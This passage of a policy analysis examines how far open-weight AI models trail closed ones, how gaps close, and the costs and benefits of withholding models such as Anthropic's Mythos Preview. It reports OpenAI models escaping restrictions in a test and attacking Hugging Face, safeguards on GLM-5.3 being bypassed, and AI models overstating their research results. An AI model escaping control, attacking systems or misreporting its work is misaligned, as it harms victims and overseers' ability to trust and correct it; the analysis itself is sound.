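The gap can also appear to narrow or widen depending on the starting date. yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. But the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, less than four weeks after V3, and had grown since on both public and private tests.

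Raschka's figures for individual releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models by 71 days in July 2024, Kimi K3 by 95 days two years later, and K3.1 Pro by 64 days in November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed by 175 days when it came out on 1 December.

Extrapolating a favourable trend can give unreliable results. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended a line through the lags on Artificial Analysis's main index, and it reached zero on 3 December 2026. He did not believe this projection, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement had come from coding. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a different index from the same firm.

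Open-weight models have probably trailed closed ones in general ability by a fairly steady lag of around three to six months, measured mostly on public tests. The gap has narrowed in coding and, since 2025, in hacking. Private tests suggest that the lag in general ability is longer and has grown since early 2025. There are few private tests, but they deserve extra weight because developers cannot easily train for them.

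The gap in ability, as opposed to time, has probably widened during 2026. On 1 September, Mozilla counted five points between the best closed and open models on Epoch's general index. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 alone raised the closed record by that much, from 169 to 174. Faster progress also makes the same lag in time a larger gap in ability. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, which is Mozilla's figure, a closed model with a four-month lead could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as an open one. If it doubles every 3.6 months, which is METR's figure, a three-month lead gives a factor of about 1.8.

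## What closes a gap between public and withheld versions, and what keeps it open?

Open-weight models have stayed roughly three to six months behind closed ones for several years, while both improved enormously. The lag can hold steady only if followers reach each new level of ability about as quickly as leaders move beyond it. They can do this by obtaining the leaders' work or by building an equivalent for less money.

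### Leaks, theft and people who change jobs

The fastest way to close a gap is to get hold of the weights, as outsiders did when LLaMA leaked. But leaked weights don't come with the means to make the next model, such as the training data, the training code and records of failed experiments. The gap therefore reopens when the developer finishes a better model.

Theft helps the public catch up only if the thief publishes the weights. An intelligence service that stole a model would probably keep it secret, because publishing would alert the owner and give the model to everyone else. Estimates of lag compare models that people can openly use, so they would not reflect such a theft.

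Employees can carry methods to a new employer without taking any files. Cloutier and colleagues mention the "Mistral exodus" of 2023, when researchers left Meta's AI laboratory for Mistral, then a new French company. That December Mistral released Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that, in their account, helped open developers progress towards GPT-4's level of ability. Meta published a lot of its research, so it is hard to say how much unpublished knowledge the researchers took with them.

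Recruitment can also reveal what a company is working on. Cloutier and colleagues count one of OpenAI's papers and its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown as early signs that it was developing models that reason at length. By mid-2024, every major laboratory was publishing research on the subject, before OpenAI released o1-preview that September.

### How much does distillation contribute?

A follower can also distill a leader's model by training on its answers, without having its weights. This is often much cheaper than finding good answers by trial and error. But it requires access to the leader's model, so a developer can prevent it by keeping the model entirely internal and giving up the revenue.

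The best-known accusation came in January 2025, when OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In September 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek denied deliberately copying those outputs but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included text written by OpenAI's models. Even if OpenAI was right, its accusation does not show how many months DeepSeek saved.

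Cloutier and colleagues name distillation and reverse-engineering among the reasons that "nothing stays secret forever", but they do not estimate how much distillation contributes. Release dates cannot settle this, because a company that distils a model and a company that independently imitates it would both catch up some months after the original appears. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the original model's answers. A company that is catching up could do this, but it has little reason to publish the result.

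Kimi K3.1 Pro provides weak evidence about what closes the gap. If Anthropic's limits on access to Claude Mythos 5 and Moonshot's removal of hacking data both worked as described, then copying records of Mythos 5 breaking into networks was not the main way K3.1 Pro matched it at hacking. Moonshot could still have used other closed models to teach K3.1 Pro general programming, which hacking depends on heavily.

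### The price of a fixed ability

A follower that copies nothing can still wait for the price of training to fall. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, so the price had fallen by a factor of about 3.8 each year. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth as much, which is a fall by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

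Suppose a leader spends B to reach some ability, and the cost of reaching it then falls by a factor r each year. After t years the cost is B/r^t. A follower that can spend a fraction f of the leader's budget can afford the ability when B/r^t = fB, so the lag in years is

t = ln(1/f) / ln(r)

| Follower's budget as a share of the leader's | r = 3 | r = 3.9 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7.6 months | 6.1 months | 3.6 months |
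| 1/10 | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 1/100 | 4.2 years | 3.4 years | 2 years |

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget takes only twice as long to catch up as one with a tenth, so a larger budget advantage delays followers less than one might expect.

The middle column uses figures from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025). Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume there that each year, better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of computing by 2.8 and better hardware multiplies the computing a dollar buys by 1.4, for a combined factor of 3.9.

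Progress from published methods alone may be slower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs and training techniques made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 per year. With hardware improving by a factor of 1.4 per year, r is about 2.6, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be 2.4 years behind.

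Patel and Han warn that their results may not apply to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think that new designs mattered mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, an effect that a test on small models cannot measure.

The formula also gives the spending that a particular lag would require if falling cost were the only cause of catching up. For a four-month lag, open developers would have to spend 69% as much as the leader at r = 3, or 46% at r = 10. For the eight-month lag that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, they would have to spend 48% or 22%, respectively. Open developers probably spend less than most of these figures imply, although few companies publish their budgets. If so, distillation, leaked ideas or some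 other shortcut must account for the rest of their speed. A follower also avoids some of the leader's failed experiments, so it can spend less to get the same result.

### What the formula leaves out

Both budgets in the formula stay fixed, and both companies benefit from the same methods. If the follower's budget doubles every year, r effectively becomes 2r. At r = 3, a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's budget then catches up in 1.3 years rather than 2.1.

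Unpublished methods, by contrast, lengthen the lag. If secret methods let the leader reach the same ability with 1/m of the money, the lag becomes ln(m/f)/ln(r). At r = 3, a secret that halves the cost adds 7.6 months, whatever the follower's budget. The advantage ends early if someone publishes or rediscovers the method.

Some methods also help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers: "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each word, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. A follower with a small budget could gain almost nothing from such a method, even after reading about it on the day of publication.

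The formula also omits the skill needed to make a large run work. Pilz and colleagues point out that a company with plenty of computing power can still fail to produce a powerful model. As a run grows, the calculations may become unstable or the machines run out of memory. Engineers learn to prevent such failures partly by experiencing them, and a published description of the final design may not explain what went wrong along the way.

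### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Pilz and colleagues argue that falling costs have two effects. More people can afford any given level of performance (the "access effect"), and everyone, including the leader, gets more performance for the same money (the "performance effect"). If training becomes half as expensive, a university may be able to match last year's best model, but the company that built that model can build a better one. Abilities therefore spread, while the biggest spenders still discover new ones first.

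They also expect leaders to extend their advantage by increasing spending faster than others do and keeping some technical advances private. A leader's advantage shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. For instance, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement is worth very little.

Gundlach and colleagues think language models may be approaching a ceiling of this kind. They compare the best models with "meek" ones, which developers train on a small fixed budget. Their measure is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They use a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs:

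loss = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the amount of computing, adjusted for better algorithms. The loss cannot fall below 1.7 however large C becomes, and multiplying C by ten removes only about 30% of the loss above 1.7.

Suppose two developers start with $1,000 each. One multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year and the other keeps its spending constant, but both benefit equally from better algorithms and hardware. By the paper's formula, the gap in loss grows for about 3.3 years and then shrinks. It is less than half its peak after ten years and about 6% of its peak after twenty. The timing is uncertain, since an older scaling law puts the peak at around ten years.

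Yet the lag in time never stops growing in this example. After ten years, the developer with the fixed budget has reached the level that its rival passed 4.8 years earlier, and it falls almost six months further behind every year. The loss gap shrinks because each additional year of progress lowers the leader's loss so little. The meek model has "caught up" only if the small remaining difference in loss doesn't matter.

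*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by the same research group, proves that the gap between a developer with a fixed budget and a leader eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. The gap can persist or grow forever on a measure without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete.

Suppose a task has many steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. A follower makes an error on 1% of steps and a leader on 0.5%. Some years later, both have cut their error rates tenfold.

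| | Follower | Leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a ten-step task, first test | 90.4% | 95.1% | 4.7 points |
| Success on a ten-step task, second test | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| Length at which it succeeds half the time, first test | 69 steps | 138 steps | 69 steps |
| Length at which it succeeds half the time, second test | 693 steps | 1,386 steps | 693 steps |

Someone who only needs ten-step tasks done would see the two models converge, while someone with long projects would see the leader get further ahead. Fogelson and colleagues give chess as a real example. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so more computing power is useless for that purpose, but a stronger chess program can still beat a weaker one.

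Some dangerous abilities resemble the ten-step task. Once a model can reliably guide a beginner through the important steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that many developers may eventually reach such a threshold, even if only the leaders can reach it today. Other harms can grow with no obvious limit, for example as an attacker hits more targets or adapts to defenders more quickly.

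### The two arguments in 2026

The hacking results fit Pilz and colleagues' argument well, since Anthropic already had a better model by the time K3.1 Pro made abilities like those of Mythos 5 public. There is less evidence that the leaders' advantage, measured in time, is growing. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag has barely changed, and AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking has fallen.

Those figures are a weak test of the argument by Gundlach and colleagues, because the best open-weight models were not trained on small budgets. Moonshot's must have cost far more than $1,000 to train. A fairer test holds the user's hardware fixed. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that models small enough to run on consumer graphics processors matched the best models from a year or less before. This is evidence that capabilities spread quickly to ordinary users, but many small models are trained by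 distillation from large ones, so someone still had to pay for the large model.

Gundlach and colleagues' own data were mixed. On a broad test of knowledge, the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens quickly approached the best models overall. But when they compared models by size, as a rough substitute for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing.

Models' scores can also converge just because a test has a maximum score. On the mathematics problems that CAISI used, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have seemed to catch up with GPT-5.5 whether or not DeepSeek was gaining on OpenAI.

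Closed developers also release new models much more often than they used to. Cloutier and colleagues count an average of 213 days between releases in the period up to 2024, 120 days in the next period and 51 days in the latest, which OpenAI and Anthropic led. The first period included a slower stretch after GPT-4, when OpenAI worked mainly on making that model cheaper and faster. During that stretch, DeepSeek V3 almost caught up with GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 on the paper's combined tests against GPT-4o's 95.5. Open developers can close a gap when the leader pauses to cut costs, but they have had few such opportunities since.

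### Can AI rediscover a secret method?

If AI models could reinvent an unpublished method from scratch, a secret might last only until a rival set its own models to work on the problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this. Epoch AI asked AI models to find a technique that worked as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Human researchers had recently published the method, but the models had never seen it.

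OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models had training data that covered the method, and they did better but still did not fully solve the task. Even knowing that a method exists, and something of how it works, may not be enough to reproduce its benefit.

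In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) got similar results with a different design. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing, then asked the papers' original authors to grade the work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

Three research problems are a very small sample, and models are improving so quickly that these results may soon be out of date. The tests also had AI working alone, whereas a rival company would put experienced people in charge and use AI for the engineering, which the agents in the second test already did well. For now, an unpublished training method seems reasonably safe from a competitor that has only computing power and a good model.

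### OpenAI's faster pretraining

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published data that may show what a private advance looks like from inside a leading company. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well thirteen OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 predicted a fixed set of text from the company's own code. The scores are for the models after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

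METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and colleagues, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, each reduction in loss takes more computing than the last, so progress should have slowed. OpenAI must have increased its computing much faster than before, found better methods, or both.

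In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues for a fairly mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

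If gw is right, the data are weaker evidence that OpenAI will keep accelerating, but still evidence that know-how and private research can sustain a lead. OpenAI, one of the world's best-funded laboratories, needed about two years to solve its problems with large training runs. A follower with less money and no access to OpenAI's records might need longer, unless it avoided the same problems.

There are several reasons for caution. OpenAI used a small amount of text for the measurement, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write working code and solve scientific problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet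 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of ability have not accelerated in the same way. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

The broader indices may show another method that took time to spread. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger observes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's general index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both companies benefited from the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, about a year apart.

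Secrecy can't explain all of that delay, because DeepSeek published its own method for training a reasoning model in January 2025. Anthropic may have needed time to make the technique work at scale, or it may have had other priorities. Cloutier and colleagues say it was focusing on programming tools at the time and did not compete for top scores on reasoning tests.

The pretraining data do not yet show whether OpenAI's faster progress has increased its lead over open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro was still only about two months behind in November, nine months after the acceleration began. But that comparison leaves out the stronger internal model in OpenAI's data. Outsiders cannot score K3.1 Pro on the same text, because that text comes from OpenAI's private code. OpenAI could, since anyone can download the weights, but it would have to adjust for differences in how models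 split text into tokens.

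## What is gained and lost while a stronger version is withheld?

Open-weight models have eventually matched most of the abilities that closed models had first. A developer that withholds a strong model therefore gains time but not permanent control. Whether the delay does more good than harm depends on how other people use that time.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". In her account, it starts when people can clearly foresee what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and ends when that ability is widely available.

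Toner's argument rests on the falling price of any fixed ability. A government can watch the frontier by following the few companies able to afford the largest training runs, but to stop terrorists from getting help with a virus, it has to control a fixed level of ability, which more people can afford every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Even real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out, and they worked as well as they did because enriched uranium is hard to get.

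Toner would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability and use the time to prepare for it. To prepare for hacking, she suggests training the operators of power grids and other essential services, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biological weapons, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and investing in vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues for adapting to AI's abilities as well as trying to limit them.

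The buffer can be lengthened if a developer postpones the date when everyone has the ability, or if testers recognise earlier that it is coming. Earlier warning has a much smaller downside, because nobody has to go without a model. Toner thought that tests of biological knowledge had already given a clear enough warning to begin work on defences.

She also admits that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive at once, or operators of essential services might take too long to change their habits. Someone could also discover a technique that makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. She limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

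To use the buffer to fix a software flaw, someone has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write a patch and get users to install it. If any step takes longer than the buffer lasts, users are still exposed when attackers get a comparable model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best test of the idea so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

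Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect over 100 million people. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

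A week later Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, while selected users could use Claude Mythos 5. The company kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Any customer can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

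By then, Anthropic was making the model available but withholding permission to use certain abilities. It could do this only because it ran both versions on machines it controlled.

In October the company also set up three levels of access for approved security professionals. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of these levels on 50 hacking tasks, using another model, Claude Opus 5.5. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. At the level meant for defensive work, the safeguards still blocked 46 tasks. At the next level, for people authorised to attack systems to test them, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

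How long the buffer lasted depends on which model ended it. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that comparable models had "now arrived". But they wrote for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and Epoch AI's cybersecurity index still placed GLM-5.3 somewhat below Mythos Preview. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first model to match Mythos Preview, the buffer lasted about seven months, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag in hacking.

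### Many flaws found, few fixed

By 22 May the project's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. In October Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July. That figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times as large.

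Outsiders cannot check the partners' totals, because a company can find and fix flaws in its own software without telling anyone. Firefox is an exception. Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both the model and the engineers' own improved methods of directing such models and filtering the results.

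Anthropic has published much more about the open-source projects it scanned itself. The table shows its figures for 2 November, as reported in Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
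| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. At the average pace since April, roughly 90 a month, patching the rest would take another four years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic had sent many of the reports recently and may have missed some patches. But the proportion was not much better in May, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws.

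Most of the delay comes from the time people need to check and fix flaws. In its May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks and said that some maintainers, often volunteers, had asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also had a backlog of its own discoveries, and by October had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could pay to use.

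That last figure raises the question of how much the defenders needed the withheld model. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and found it suspicious that so few had been patched. Anthropic conceded part of this, writing that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review by Epoch AI, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If that is right, withholding the model delayed attackers more than it would have delayed defenders, who could do much of their searching with weaker models.

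The harshest outside count, 217 repairs, comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. Cornelißen points out that its figure is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, which leaves out patches that maintainers published without replying to the company. VulnCheck has better evidence for the burden on maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine.

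VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. It might equally be a sign of success, since the flaws were found early so that they could be fixed before anyone used them.

### A repair is also a clue

By convention, someone who finds a software flaw gives the maintainer 90 days before describing it in public. If someone finds a flaw more than two months into a five-month buffer and the maintainer uses the full 90 days, attackers will have a comparable model before the flaw is fixed.

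Anthropic plans to cut its vulnerability disclosure period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The change takes effect in January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). The reason given is that AI has made it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw while the maintainer is working on it (Zorz, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). But a shorter period puts more pressure on maintainers, who were already the slowest part of the process.

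A repair does not protect users until they receive it. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can read a repair before Mozilla ships it and work out what was wrong. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested how well GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, could exploit this "patch gap". *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model used unshipped repairs to attack all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

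The researchers allowed the model 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. Their project cost more than $100,000, mainly because they had to build a realistic test environment and run preliminary experiments. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the researchers spent about as much on them.

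Firefox now ships updates every week. Suppose a repair appears in the public code at a random moment in the week and ships with the next update. An attacker who needs two days to build an attack will finish before the update for five repairs in seven, and one who needs 12 hours will finish in time for 13 in 14. If updates were daily, the slower attacker would never finish in time and the faster one would do so for half the repairs. In practice, users may wait longer for a repair, because Mozilla may test it in a trial version first and some people are slow to update.

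Ament and colleagues advise companies to ship security repairs faster or keep them private until they are ready to ship. Mozilla normally hides its detailed bug reports for several months after a repair, but that doesn't help much if the repaired code reveals the flaw. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes a security researcher who has already seen an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public and use it against government customers.

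Giving defenders a strong model early can backfire if repairs reach users slowly. Attackers can use each published repair to see where the flaw is, so their weaker models no longer have to find it unaided.

### When does publication favour attackers?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask what determines whether publishing research does more to help people misuse a technology or to help others protect against misuse. They consider whether attackers would have gained the same knowledge anyway, how well attackers and defenders can use it, how much effort people will put into a defence, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread.

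They warned AI researchers against borrowing their rules from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the maintainer can write one patch and send it to everyone. Other weaknesses cannot be fixed this way. Nobody can make the population immune to a new virus in two weeks, and people who are easily fooled by a cloned voice will not all become sceptical at once.

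Under this framework, a short delay makes more sense for hacking than for biology. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox in a few months. That would not be enough time to produce the vaccines on Toner's list, so a developer worried about biological misuse would need a much longer delay or an earlier warning. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding fall in between, because replacement ciphers exist but organisations need months or years to install them.

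It also shows that publishing a flaw and publishing a model that finds flaws are different decisions. A maintainer can prepare for a flaw's publication by fixing one program, but preparing for the model's release would require everyone to fix flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Defenders outside the chosen group

The strongest objection to withholding is that it protects only the people a developer chooses. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools. It had approved about 200, at most one in a thousand of that number. A small hospital or a town's water company runs its own badly configured network, which nobody at Microsoft or Cisco was going to search for weaknesses.

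Anthropic can reply that much of the benefit still reaches people without access to Mythos. When the Linux developers repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. That is a good reason to begin with the makers of shared software, but their repairs do not cover an organisation's own programs or mistakes in how it set up its systems.

Partners also had to worry about what they could tell others. In May, US congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks, as Quartz (2026) reported. But two partners, Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, had already publicly credited Mythos with finding flaws in their software.

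In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked another company, Hugging Face, after escaping their restrictions during an internal test and reaching the internet. One of them was an unreleased model that OpenAI described as "even more capable" than its public ones. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, writes that several leading closed models reportedly gave Hugging Face's engineers no meaningful help, because their safety rules could not distinguish the victim from the attacker. The engineers used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines, to analyse the attack and trace what it had done.

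Wei is a former correspondent for China's state broadcaster and was writing an opinion piece, so the story's neat moral deserves some suspicion. Still, the incident counts against withholding in two ways. Keeping a model's weights private did not protect Hugging Face from it. The engineers also needed a model that would do the work immediately, and GLM-5.2 was good enough even though it was several months behind the frontier in hacking.

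Anthropic's levels of approved access partly solve this, because a security team with the right level would not get the same refusals. But a team has to apply before the emergency, and even the defensive level blocked most tasks in the October test. A company that has never thought of itself as a target probably won't have applied, but it can download an open-weight model the same day if it has the machines to run it.

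### Scrutiny and power

When a developer withholds a model, outsiders also lose the chance to check the developer's claims about it. Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The company had a reason not to share details, since describing unrepaired flaws would help attackers. It offered a partial solution by publishing SHA hashes (short fingerprints) of documents describing many of the flaws. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company had written it by April. This can prove that Anthropic knew about a flaw, but not that another model would have missed it.

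Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) made the broadest case against relying on closed models. Well over a hundred companies and organisations signed it, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Meta, NVIDIA and Hugging Face. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They also argued that closed models can be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders don't notice, and that depending on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They said open weights let many teams look for faults, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

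Eight of Glasswing's eleven launch partners signed the letter, so some of the companies asking for defenders to have comparable models already had privileged access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not sign. Many signatories sell computing, build products on open models or compete with Anthropic, and would profit from the policy they recommended. OpenAI and Google also keep their strongest models closed. The letter opposes government restrictions on open weights but does not commit any signatory to publishing its best model, so it is weaker evidence against voluntary withholding than its language suggests.

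The worry about power is still serious. During the buffer, the developer decides who can defend themselves with the best tool and what they pay for it, and it gets to use the tool first. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The developer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, notes with some discomfort that Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, later became products for sale. A company that profits from selling protection has a financial reason to keep comparable models out of public hands, even if it believes they are dangerous.

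The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can recall them. Fasano and colleagues, for example, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. But apart from Z.ai's chosen security partners, defenders received it on the same day as attackers, and attackers, unlike defenders, did not have to wait for volunteers to approve patches. The experts Axios consulted in July expected attackers to benefit from AI two or three years before defenders did.

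A week after the letter, Thinking Machines proposed a policy between the two positions. Defenders learn by working with capable models, but each increase in access lets in more people who might misuse them. The company would therefore widen access in steps, through monitored services, hosted fine-tuning and approved groups of defenders, and take each next step when the evidence supports it. It wants the steps to be quick, because lessons from an old model may be useless against a new one.

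Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 lasted only two weeks. Axios reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments. Anthropic says that patching a single serious flaw also takes two weeks on average, so Z.ai's partners had time to repair a flaw they found on the first day, but probably not one they found in the second week.

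## Who decides when withheld weights may be released, and by what rule?

Z.ai set its own two-week delay, just as OpenAI decided how long to withhold GPT-2 and Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview. In 2026 several developers tried to replace such one-off decisions with written rules. DeepSeek's rule is the most specific, because it bases permission to publish a model's weights on how the model compares with its rivals.

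### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its new policy on its website. The company promised to keep publishing weights, but it now requires one approval to offer a model as a hosted service and another to release the model's weights. Passing the first review does not guarantee passing the second, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek can filter requests and answers on its own servers, but people who download the weights don't have to run those filters.

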